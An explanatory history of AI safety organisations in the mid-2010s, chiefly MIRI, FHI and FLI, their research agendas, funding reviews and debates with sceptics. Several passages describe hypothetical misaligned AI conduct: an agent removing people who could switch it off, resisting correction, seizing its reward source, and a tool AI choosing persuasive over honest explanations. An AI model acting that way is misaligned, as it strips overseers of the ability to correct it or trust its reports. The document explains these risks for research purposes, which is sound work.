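# AI Safety Organisations in the Mid-2010s: Who They Were, What They Did and How They Worked Together

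## What did "AI safety" mean in 2015, and who worked on it?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially from systems whose goals differ from what people want. At the start of 2014, two small institutes, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford, did most of this work. By the end of 2017, several dozen groups in universities, charities and companies had taken it up, and well-known computer scientists were arguing about it in the press. The new organisations disagreed a good deal about what the work involved, and their activities ranged from proving theorems to holding meetings between officials and executives.

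In 2015 most of these groups still described themselves with a handful of terms other than "AI safety", several of which came from philosophy.

### The vocabulary

Existential risk was the broadest of these terms. In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The definition would cover an engineered plague that killed everyone, but Bostrom excluded world wars fought with conventional weapons because humanity could eventually recover from them.

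A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, such as physics, programming and negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess.

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, described the difficulty in a 2014 comment that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, reproduced on its website. If a system optimises an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it sets, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective restrains them. If people care about one of those variables, they get a result they hate even though the system worked as designed.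 For example, a controller that minimises a factory's costs, with no term in its objective for the river outside, will dump waste in the river if that saves money.

Russell proposed having machines learn the objective by watching people, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. His example, in a piece for the online discussion site Edge, was a household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning and infers that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot then acts on what its owner values, without coming to want coffee itself.

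Solving value alignment would still leave open who builds the system, who controls it and what their rivals do in the meantime. Research on how governments, companies and researchers should handle advanced AI was called AI strategy; later writers usually call it AI governance. One question it covers is what a nuclear power should do if it expects a rival to automate its military planning. Daniel Dewey managed AI grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. His *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) distinguished strategic risks, which arise from how influential actors respond to advanced AI, from misalignment risks, which arise when systems do not reliably do what people want.

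Strategy received little attention within the field in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published that August, was Open Philanthropy's first survey of AI risks. Open Philanthropy's staff understood that the most active organisations had not concentrated on the use of AI for weapons or social control. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the funder and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to them that military and geopolitical risks might be among the most serious and least studied.

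People also divided their worries into near-term and long-term. Near-term worries concerned AI already in use, and the stock example was the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading played a part. Long-term worries concerned much more capable future AI, such as systems that ran a government and that nobody understood well enough to overrule. Both examples come from Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who also advised Open Philanthropy, and he treated them as the same problem, opacity, at two scales. The categories overlapped, and GiveWell expected research on surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment to be useful for both. But the funder itself was mostly interested in long-term risks. When it made AI a priority in 2016, its director Holden Karnofsky wrote in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: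 The Philanthropic Opportunity* that he did not think the risks he had in mind applied to the AI systems of the day.

### Bostrom's argument, and the people who told him to relax

Much of the public attention traced back to one book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in July 2014. Its argument starts from the observation, also made in the Oxford Martin School's notice of *Superintelligence* (2014), that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that people could end up in the same position towards machines. Bostrom thought AI might advance quickly from human level to far beyond it, which could give the first such system a decisive lead over everyone else. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that high intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about the digits of pi. He considered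 such a machine technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that an agent with almost any final goal has reasons to gather resources and remove threats to itself. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he gave the example of a superintelligent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it might get rid of people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain usable atoms.

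These arguments were not new to people who had followed the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had made similar ones for years, but now more people felt able to repeat them. At the end of 2016, the blogger Peter (2016) guessed in *The AI Safety Landscape* that the book seemed academic and neutral enough for people to cite comfortably, whereas MIRI's versions had lacked prestige in universities. This is one observer's impression, but it is plausible.

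Many people who built AI for a living thought it was far too early for alarm. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to relax, arguing that machines with intentions of their own were much further off than they thought. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and he did not know how to work on it productively now. The comparison became well known, and he was still making it in March 2016, when he added that he had no objection to committees on the question but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

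Some of this criticism disputed claims that the case for AI safety didn't depend on. Ng saw no path from current software to software that turns "evil", and doubted that anyone was on the way to building sentient machines. Brooks wrote about malevolent machines. But a paperclip maximiser would need neither malice nor sentience to be dangerous. Russell had already complained that many critics attacked the wrong scenario, and GiveWell agreed with him. Its researchers had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks, and found most of what they collected unconvincing.

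The point about timing is harder to brush off. If nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, then work done now may be worthless by the time it matters. GiveWell's researchers granted this. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that people closer to the event might do all the work that counted. They also listed ways in which Bostrom's story could fail even if very capable AI arrived:

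- A dangerous system would have to reason across an extremely broad range of subjects, and narrower systems might change the world first.
- It would have to be an agent, meaning something that predicts the consequences of its possible actions, scores them and picks the best, and useful tools that do nothing of the kind might come earlier.
- It might satisfy a bad goal in a harmless way, for instance by tampering with its own reward signal.
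- Progress from below human level to above it might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from rivalling the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

They still favoured preparing, because the stakes were so large and a research field takes years to mature. Some of the experts in a survey by Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller had also given a 10% chance of machines matching typical people in most professions within ten years, though GiveWell had not vetted those judgements. The more direct answer to Ng was a short list of research topics from Amodei and Steinhardt. It included getting a learning system to detect when it is likely to be wrong, keeping it reliable when its surroundings change, and making its decisions easier to understand. Researchers could start on any of these with the machine learning of 2015. GiveWell admitted that it was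 hard to know in advance whether progress on them would reduce the risks from a superintelligence.

Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle how far off superintelligence was by polling fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He reported the results in September 2016 in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Eighty fellows replied, 41% of those he approached. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

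This does not refute Bostrom, although Etzioni thought it did. Bostrom and Müller's survey had found a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by mid-century. Someone with that view could easily answer "more than 25 years" to a question about superintelligence, and Russell, who was worried about AI risk, had given Etzioni that answer. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that Bostrom's book owed its influence to its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, the two also criticised the poll's design and found its results similar to the earlier survey's, and Etzioni responded constructively and apologised.

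A separate survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gives a better idea of opinion in the profession. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Nearly half wanted more safety research than was being done, while 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority.

### Who was on the list

Two lists of organisations, about a year and a half apart, show who was.

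Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard doctoral student, drew up the earlier one in a set of slides, *Organizations focusing on existential risks*. The slides are undated, but they mention a lecture of 26 February 2014, and the last of them sets out how a new East Coast group might fit in. That group became the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Krakovna helped to found that spring. She named four active organisations:

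- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England
- FHI
- MIRI
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American group with people in several cities

Only MIRI was dedicated to AI. Krakovna's slides list AI as one of about five subjects at CSER, along with synthetic biology and global warming. The GCRI papers she selected covered topics such as accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. She set aside six other organisations as less focused or less active, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and JASON, which advises the American government on defence science. Her list was short because the field was small. GiveWell (2014) reviewed the same field that February and also found only a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general.

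The later list comes from Open Philanthropy's August 2015 overview. Its researchers labelled the overview "shallow", meaning that they stopped work after a fixed time. The copy now on the website of the funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and has a table of five organisations, each with its own statement of purpose. Like the earlier list, the table includes CSER, FHI and MIRI. It adds FLI and Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), and omits GCRI.

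The phrase "AI safety" appears in none of the five statements, which describe quite different aims. CSER aimed to study and mitigate "risks that could lead to human extinction", and FHI to address "big-picture questions for human civilization". Neither statement mentions AI. FLI called itself a volunteer-run research and outreach organisation, concerned with existential risks and, for the moment, with human-level AI. MIRI did mathematics so that "smarter-than-human artificial intelligence has a positive impact". AI100 had a much more ordinary subject, how AI would affect the way people "work, live and play", but its topics also included the loss of control over superintelligent systems.

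The lists differ mostly because they were made for different purposes. Krakovna was looking for sister organisations, so she listed groups that worked on existential risk, while Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund work on AI, so it listed groups in that field. GCRI fits Krakovna's list better, and AI100 would have been out of place on her slides even if it had existed when she made them.

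Both lists omit DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in January 2014 and whose founders had insisted on an AI ethics board. Open Philanthropy counted only non-profit and academic institutes. Both lists also omit the Foundational Research Institute, which dated from 2013 and worked on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. The 2015 list leaves out AI Impacts, a forecasting project started in 2014, and The Future Society, founded at Harvard Kennedy School the same year. Apart from AI100, no group on either list focused mainly on AI's present effects on society.

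Other lists could look very different. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Organisations working on multiple global catastrophic risks*, named nineteen, including the Brookings Institution, the Council on Foreign Relations and the World Economic Forum. Armstrong was an insider who worked at FHI, but he counted any organisation that dealt with several global risks, which included large policy institutes and excluded MIRI, which dealt with only one. Alexei Turchin, in *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, complained that a much-praised 2015 map by the mathematician Andrew Critch ignored groups that shared the aim of preventing global risks but had a different view of the world. The same complaint would apply to Krakovna and Open Philanthropy, who listed the people they knew or had been reading.

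The table below is somewhat broader and runs to the end of 2017. Founding years depend on what counts as a founding. For example, Krakovna dated CSER to 2012, while Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists its launch in July 2013.

| Organisation | Founded | Place | Legal form | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Berkeley | Non-profit | Mathematics of safe AI |
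| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford | University institute | Humanity's long-term future |
| DeepMind | 2010 | London | Company, owned by Google from 2014 | General-purpose AI |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | Several US cities | Non-profit | Global catastrophes of all kinds |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Cambridge, England | University centre | Extinction risks |
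| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Boston area | Non-profit | Outreach, conferences, grants |
| The Future Society (TFS) | 2014 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Non-profit | Policy on emerging technology |
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Berkeley | Project funded through MIRI | Forecasting AI progress |
| One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) | 2014 | Stanford | University programme | AI's effects on society |
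| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | 2015, opened 2016 | Cambridge, England | University centre | Near- and long-term effects of AI |
| OpenAI | 2015 | San Francisco | Non-profit | General-purpose AI |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Berkeley | University centre | Value alignment |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | San Francisco | Non-profit with member organisations | Shared good practice |
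| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | 2017 | Berkeley | Non-profit | Practical help for researchers |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | New York | University institute | AI's present social effects |

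## How did the two oldest groups, in Berkeley and Oxford, differ?

MIRI was a charity outside the universities, and its researchers were trying to work out the mathematics that a safe AI system would need. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and its researchers wrote about humanity's prospects in general, for other academics and increasingly for governments. The two were about the same size in mid-2015. Open Philanthropy put the annual budget of each at about $1 million, although MIRI ended up spending $1.65 million that year. Their leaders also agreed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous.

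Bostrom, FHI's director, thought in 2012 that it helped to have one institute inside academia and one outside. A university institute could more easily attract postdoctoral researchers and get the attention of officials and journalists, while an independent one could hire people with odd backgrounds without going through a large bureaucracy. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Berkeley institute, said much the same.

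Both arrangements had drawbacks. MIRI spent years trying to persuade outsiders that its research was good, and FHI depended on Oxford University, which eventually closed it.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to hasten the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. He then began to worry about what a superintelligent machine might do, and by 2005, when the institute started operating in Silicon Valley, it was working on those risks. Its staff had written at length about value alignment as early as 2001, when very few other people paid the problem much attention, as far as Open Philanthropy could tell.

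For its first dozen years the institute mostly tried to win people over. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, initially with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, and a popular work of Harry Potter fan fiction on the same theme. Muehlhauser later defended these priorities, saying that the institute couldn't start a research team until it had found at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

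The interest in reasoning also led to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation that trains people to think more clearly. MIRI gave it substantial support at the start, and Open Philanthropy later funded it.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

GiveWell's readers kept asking what it thought of the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then one of GiveWell's two executive directors, told them that GiveWell would not recommend the institute and that donors would probably do more for its mission by withholding their money. He had read most of the Sequences and talked at length with the institute's supporters, and he used only public information.

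The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly AI", which would let programmers give a superintelligent machine goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky doubted that any theory could be reliable enough. Even if a hundred brilliant, well-qualified people had checked a formal argument that the design was safe, he would have put the chance of disaster from switching the machine on above 90%. The argument could contain a mistake or rest on a definition of safety that left something out, which still happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The machine's picture of the world could also be wrong in a way nobody noticed until it had changed a great deal. Complex plans usually fail when people can't test them as they go, and he saw no way to test this one.

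He also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, and software that carries out the best-scoring action itself an agent. In its writings, the institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. Tools and agents both start with the same calculation: given data *D*, which action *A* would maximise quantity *P*? A tool then displays *A* and its likely consequences, whereas an agent does *A*. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, he saw no reason why a very capable machine couldn't be a tool. People could even use it to help design a safe agent.

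Even a good theory of Friendly AI might never matter, because specialised programs could change the world so much before anyone built a general intelligence that the earlier work became useless. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the invention of the computer. He thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

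His complaints about the organisation were just as serious. He found few publications for the number of staff and no impressive endorsements of its specific views. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned unusually well, but he saw no achievements to support this belief. In 2009, someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, accepted most of the criticism of the organisation. He explained that two former employees had taken the money, and that the institute had won court judgments ordering them to repay it. He had since consolidated its bank accounts, and at least three staff checked them regularly. He also agreed that the institute often argued vaguely, and said he was working on it.

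In his reply on tools, Yudkowsky said he thought that showing the user a plan, which Karnofsky found harmless, would be very hard to get right. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, people can't check the claim themselves. Its designers might require it to propose only plans that people understand, but the program would then be choosing explanations by their effect on a human mind, and the most effective explanation may not be the most honest. If the designers scored plans on how pleased people were with the outcome, the highest-scoring plan might be to drug those people. So designing a tool would take much the same expertise as designing an agent. He also disputed that software normally waits for permission. Factory robots don't, and high-frequency trading programs buy and sell far too fast for anyone to approve each order.

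Muehlhauser added a point about incentives. Agents are powerful, so even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh might build an agent.

These replies weakened the case for tools somewhat. Yudkowsky showed that a program could mislead its users without any desire to deceive them, although he didn't show that it would be as dangerous as a program acting on its own. The replies were less effective against the worry about untested theory. Muehlhauser granted that Friendly AI might be even harder than Karnofsky supposed, and answered that not trying would be worse. That gives donors a reason to want somebody to work on the problem, but no evidence of whether this institute could make progress on it.

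### Mathematics from 2013

In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The following month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and made technical research its main activity.

It was still a small operation. According to notes of a conversation with Karnofsky that October, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled the administration and organised workshops. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as he could, perhaps on Facebook for the first draft. The researcher Paul Christiano was developing a method for combining probability with mathematical logic that had come out of a workshop the previous November.

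By the end of 2014 MIRI had a written programme, the Agent Foundations agenda, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Its premise was that nobody knew how a highly intelligent agent ought to reason even in principle, with unlimited computing power. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon could explain how a machine might play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play, decades before a practical machine beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein thought AI safety lacked even the equivalent of Shannon's explanation.

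The agenda included questions about how an agent should reason about copies of itself and how it should make decisions when others can predict them. Another question was how to build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off even when its goals give it a reason to resist. MIRI's researchers called this property corrigibility and wrote a paper on it with Stuart Armstrong of FHI.

Much of the work on these questions involved taking a design stated in exact mathematical terms and working out how it would fail. Yudkowsky's favourite example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent. AIXI learns which actions bring it reward, so with enough intelligence it would seize control of whatever delivers the reward. Because its equations treat the agent as separate from its surroundings, it might also drop an anvil on its own head.

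### How likely is a digit that nobody has computed?

No computer can come close to calculating the digit of pi at position 10^100 (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Most people would say it has a one in ten chance of being a 7, which seems right, but ordinary probability theory does not give that answer.

Probability theory works well when facts are missing, as with a coin that has yet to land, but the definition of pi already settles the digit. The standard rules give probability 1 to every statement that follows logically from what the reasoner already knows, and 0 to every statement that contradicts it. A reasoner that obeyed them would therefore give 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the other nine. It would have to calculate the digit first, though, and no real machine has time to do every calculation. MIRI called the problem of choosing sensible probabilities without doing the calculation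 "logical uncertainty".

A reasoner should not give every uncertain statement a probability of one in ten. "The digit is odd" should get one half, and never less than "the digit is 7", because 7 is odd. In general, if *A* implies *B*, then P(*A*) should be no higher than P(*B*), but a limited reasoner may not yet have noticed the implication. It should also pick up patterns before it can prove them, and revise its probabilities when it finds a proof.

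*Logical Induction*, a September 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, proposed treating probabilities as prices on a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The traders are computer programs, and they include every betting strategy that a program can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices must be set so that no trader can keep increasing its winnings without limit while risking only a limited sum.

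If the market charges 15 cents for "this digit is a 7" at many positions, each time before anyone has calculated the digit, a very simple program can profit by selling a share at each position. After 1,000 sales it has collected $150. About 100 of the digits turn out to be 7s, so it pays out about $100 and keeps about $50, and it can continue as long as the price stays at 15 cents. If the price is 5 cents, another program can profit by buying. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless the digits contain a pattern that a quick program could find. In that case, some trader would bet on the pattern, and prices would move before anyone had proved it was real.

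The same mechanism makes related beliefs consistent with each other. If "the digit is 7" costs 10 cents and "the digit is odd" costs 8, a trader can sell the first claim and buy the second. It gains 2 cents at once and can't lose them later, because whenever it has to pay out on the first claim, it collects on the second.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet their requirement, and that the requirement implies several other desirable properties. But the guarantees apply in the long run, to whole series of statements, and give little assurance about any single digit. The algorithm is also much too slow to be useful.

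MIRI cared about this because an advanced AI would constantly face questions of the same kind. Suppose it is considering whether to run an improved version of itself. The new version's behaviour is a mathematical fact about a program, as settled as a digit of pi, but the AI has to judge it without running the program. If its designers don't understand how it makes such judgements, they can't predict which changes to itself it will accept. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what good reasoning of this kind would look like, so that people could tell whether a practical system reasoned this way. They did not expect engineers to build a betting market into such a system.

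It is debatable whether that knowledge would carry over. Engineers in 2016 were getting their best results by training large neural networks on data, and nobody writes rules of inference into such a network by hand. A theory of ideal reasoning may explain little of what the network has learned.

MIRI partly hedged against this. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, for advanced systems that resembled the machine learning of the time. Jessica Taylor, who led it, had already published an idea of this kind, which she called a quantilizer. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score, which is where a flaw in the score does the most harm. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that people might ordinarily take, keeps the top-scoring 10%, for example, and picks one of those at random. Its expected harm is then at most ten times that of picking at random from the whole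 range, however badly the designers chose the score. The designers give up some performance for this limit, which is reassuring only if the ordinary actions were very safe to begin with.

### Open Philanthropy reviews the research

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had to decide whether to give MIRI money. He worked with Dewey and with Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation. They found MIRI unusually hard to judge because its work fell between academic fields and few people had the background to assess it, so Open Philanthropy organised a review.

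MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly good. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, which would give a better idea of what an additional researcher might achieve. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) read each of the four results that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda would make AI safer, and then Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

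Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a theorem-proving program to trust its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

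MIRI had predicted much of this. Before the review began, it said that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a poor review is weak evidence against the research. But MIRI could have said the same if its research were bad, and a donor had few other ways to tell whether the research was good. Open Philanthropy couldn't think of a better test, apart from long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers, which it was already having. It noticed, however, that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most favourable of its advisers.

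Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year, awarded in August (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2016), for reasons that had little to do with the five results. It thought its assessment might be wrong, and that MIRI deserved credit for explaining value alignment early and for bringing people into the field. It also valued having some researchers who concentrated on how standard approaches could fail, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had given to the review.

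Besides its reservations about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about value alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It also gave MIRI credit for its early publicity, but didn't try to work out whether the publicity had done more good than harm.

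MIRI (2016) said the grant was the largest it had ever received. Together with a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, the grant would help MIRI double its research team again.

The following year Open Philanthropy granted $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was regarded as outstanding in the field and was also interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had looked for such an enthusiast before and not found one. By then it had also made more grants in the field, and it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

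That is a lot of money to base mainly on one anonymous opinion, but the 2016 review had not fully assessed logical induction. MIRI hadn't written the result up in time and wanted it kept confidential, so Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and no outsider assessed it. MIRI said at the time that the result was more impressive than the earlier work. Open Philanthropy's conclusion was also modest. Its advisers' combined views still left it sceptical of the research, but it now had a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

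The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI wrote in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that it hoped to raise enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share from exceeding half. In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, for much the same reasons.

### Macrostrategy at Oxford

FHI had less trouble looking respectable. Bostrom founded it in November 2005 within the Faculty of Philosophy and what is now the Oxford Martin School. Between 2008 and 2010, its researchers published 22 journal articles and 34 chapters in academic books.

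FHI's researchers called their most distinctive subject macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's long-run future and what people can do about them now. One such question is whether faster technological progress is good, or whether it matters more which technologies arrive first. The researchers drew on ethics, probability theory and forecasting, and sometimes on very indirect evidence. They took an interest in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations. One possible answer is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread through space, in which case ours might too. Another is that intelligent life hardly ever gets started, which would make the absence of aliens much less worrying.

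Some of the work was more practical. In January 2016, Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Thomas Douglas published a paper on what they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories each learn how to make a dangerous virus, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of misjudging this, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep the secret is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. So the method will probably come out, even though each laboratory is very likely to judge correctly. Bostrom and his colleagues concluded that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide, rather than simply follow their own judgement.

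Bostrom applied macrostrategy to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he finished in April 2016. Many people assumed that AI laboratories should share their work, and OpenAI had promised to do so when it started a few months earlier. Bostrom began by pointing out that openness could mean publishing source code, scientific results or data, but could also mean revealing a laboratory's safety techniques, what its systems can do, or what it intends to do with them.

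In the short term he expected most kinds of openness to do good, because more people could use new software sooner. He worried about the period just before very advanced AI. A laboratory two years ahead of its rivals can spend one of those years on safety and still finish first. If it has published everything and leads by only a month, any safety measure that takes longer than that would lose it the lead. Publishing code and scientific results may shrink the lead in this way, whereas sharing safety techniques helps whichever laboratory finishes first. The balance also depends on whose interests count, since getting the benefits of AI quickly matters more to people alive now and avoiding an accident matters more to future generations.

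The paper contains no experiment, and its argument about leads depends on guesses about how closely laboratories will compete. Bostrom presented it as a preliminary analysis. But it gave laboratory managers a practical reason to make separate decisions about code and safety techniques. MIRI's agenda did not address that choice.

### FHI in 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists four core areas: macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI strategy and the safety of biotechnology. During the year FHI grew by a third, to about 24 people including research associates and support staff, and raised £1.4 million in new pledges. Its backers were more varied than MIRI's, and over the years included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and the insurer Amlin as well as wealthy individuals.

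FHI's technical work overlapped with MIRI's. Armstrong wrote a paper with a DeepMind researcher on interrupting learning systems safely, and Owain Evans ran internships in machine learning and AI safety. Jan Leike worked with Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI on an old problem in game theory, how players can learn to predict one another when all of them are trying to do so. Ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford that May for a week-long workshop on controlling AI.

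FHI believed its advantage lay in strategy work, and planned to do more of it in 2017. It had hired Miles Brundage as a policy researcher for the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint project with Cambridge. Carrick Flynn and Allan Dafoe had started a group on the global politics of AI, with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Toby Ord was drafting a study of the atomic bomb project and its lessons for AI. FHI had also recruited Piers Millett to work on biotechnology. He used to run the United Nations office supporting the treaty against biological weapons.

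Many officials visited or consulted FHI that year, including some from the Singaporean prime minister's office and the American defence department, and two delegations from Japan's economy ministry. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, gave evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, and the committee cited an FHI submission when it recommended a standing commission on AI. In January 2017 the government said it would create one. An annual review is written partly to please donors, and nobody can tell how much FHI's evidence mattered. Still, MIRI had no comparable involvement with governments and had hardly sought any.

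### What became of them

FHI kept growing for a while. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring. But FHI could not hire without the university. According to the institute's closing statement, it had met "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy", and from 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

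The University of Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The university's own explanation was much less specific. It said it had decided to close the institute after considering how best to organise its research, as it regularly does. It acknowledged FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue working on the subject. Neither side said that the money had run out or that the research was poor.

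MIRI had no faculty above it and could change direction when its leaders changed their minds. By 2023 they had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and that year they made policy and addressing the public their priorities. Malo Bourgon, who had helped with MIRI's administration ten years earlier, announced the change in January 2024. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse.

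In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Like the Sequences, the book was for the general public, but it was meant to make readers demand government action rather than become mathematicians. In 2026 MIRI was still campaigning for an international halt. It continued some technical research but no longer expected the mathematics to be ready in time.

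## What did the Future of Life Institute do?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent its first years bringing other people together. In the first seven months of 2015, its volunteers held a private conference for leading AI researchers, published two open letters that thousands of people signed, and divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. Critics accused the people involved of frightening the public. The first letter was very mild, but FLI later became a wealthy campaigning organisation and in 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

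### A group run by volunteers

Five people founded FLI in March 2014. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Anthony Aguirre was a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Skype and CSER and was a major donor to MIRI. The others were Viktoriya Krakovna, who had drawn up the early list of organisations working on existential risk, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who later did postdoctoral research at Tufts University.

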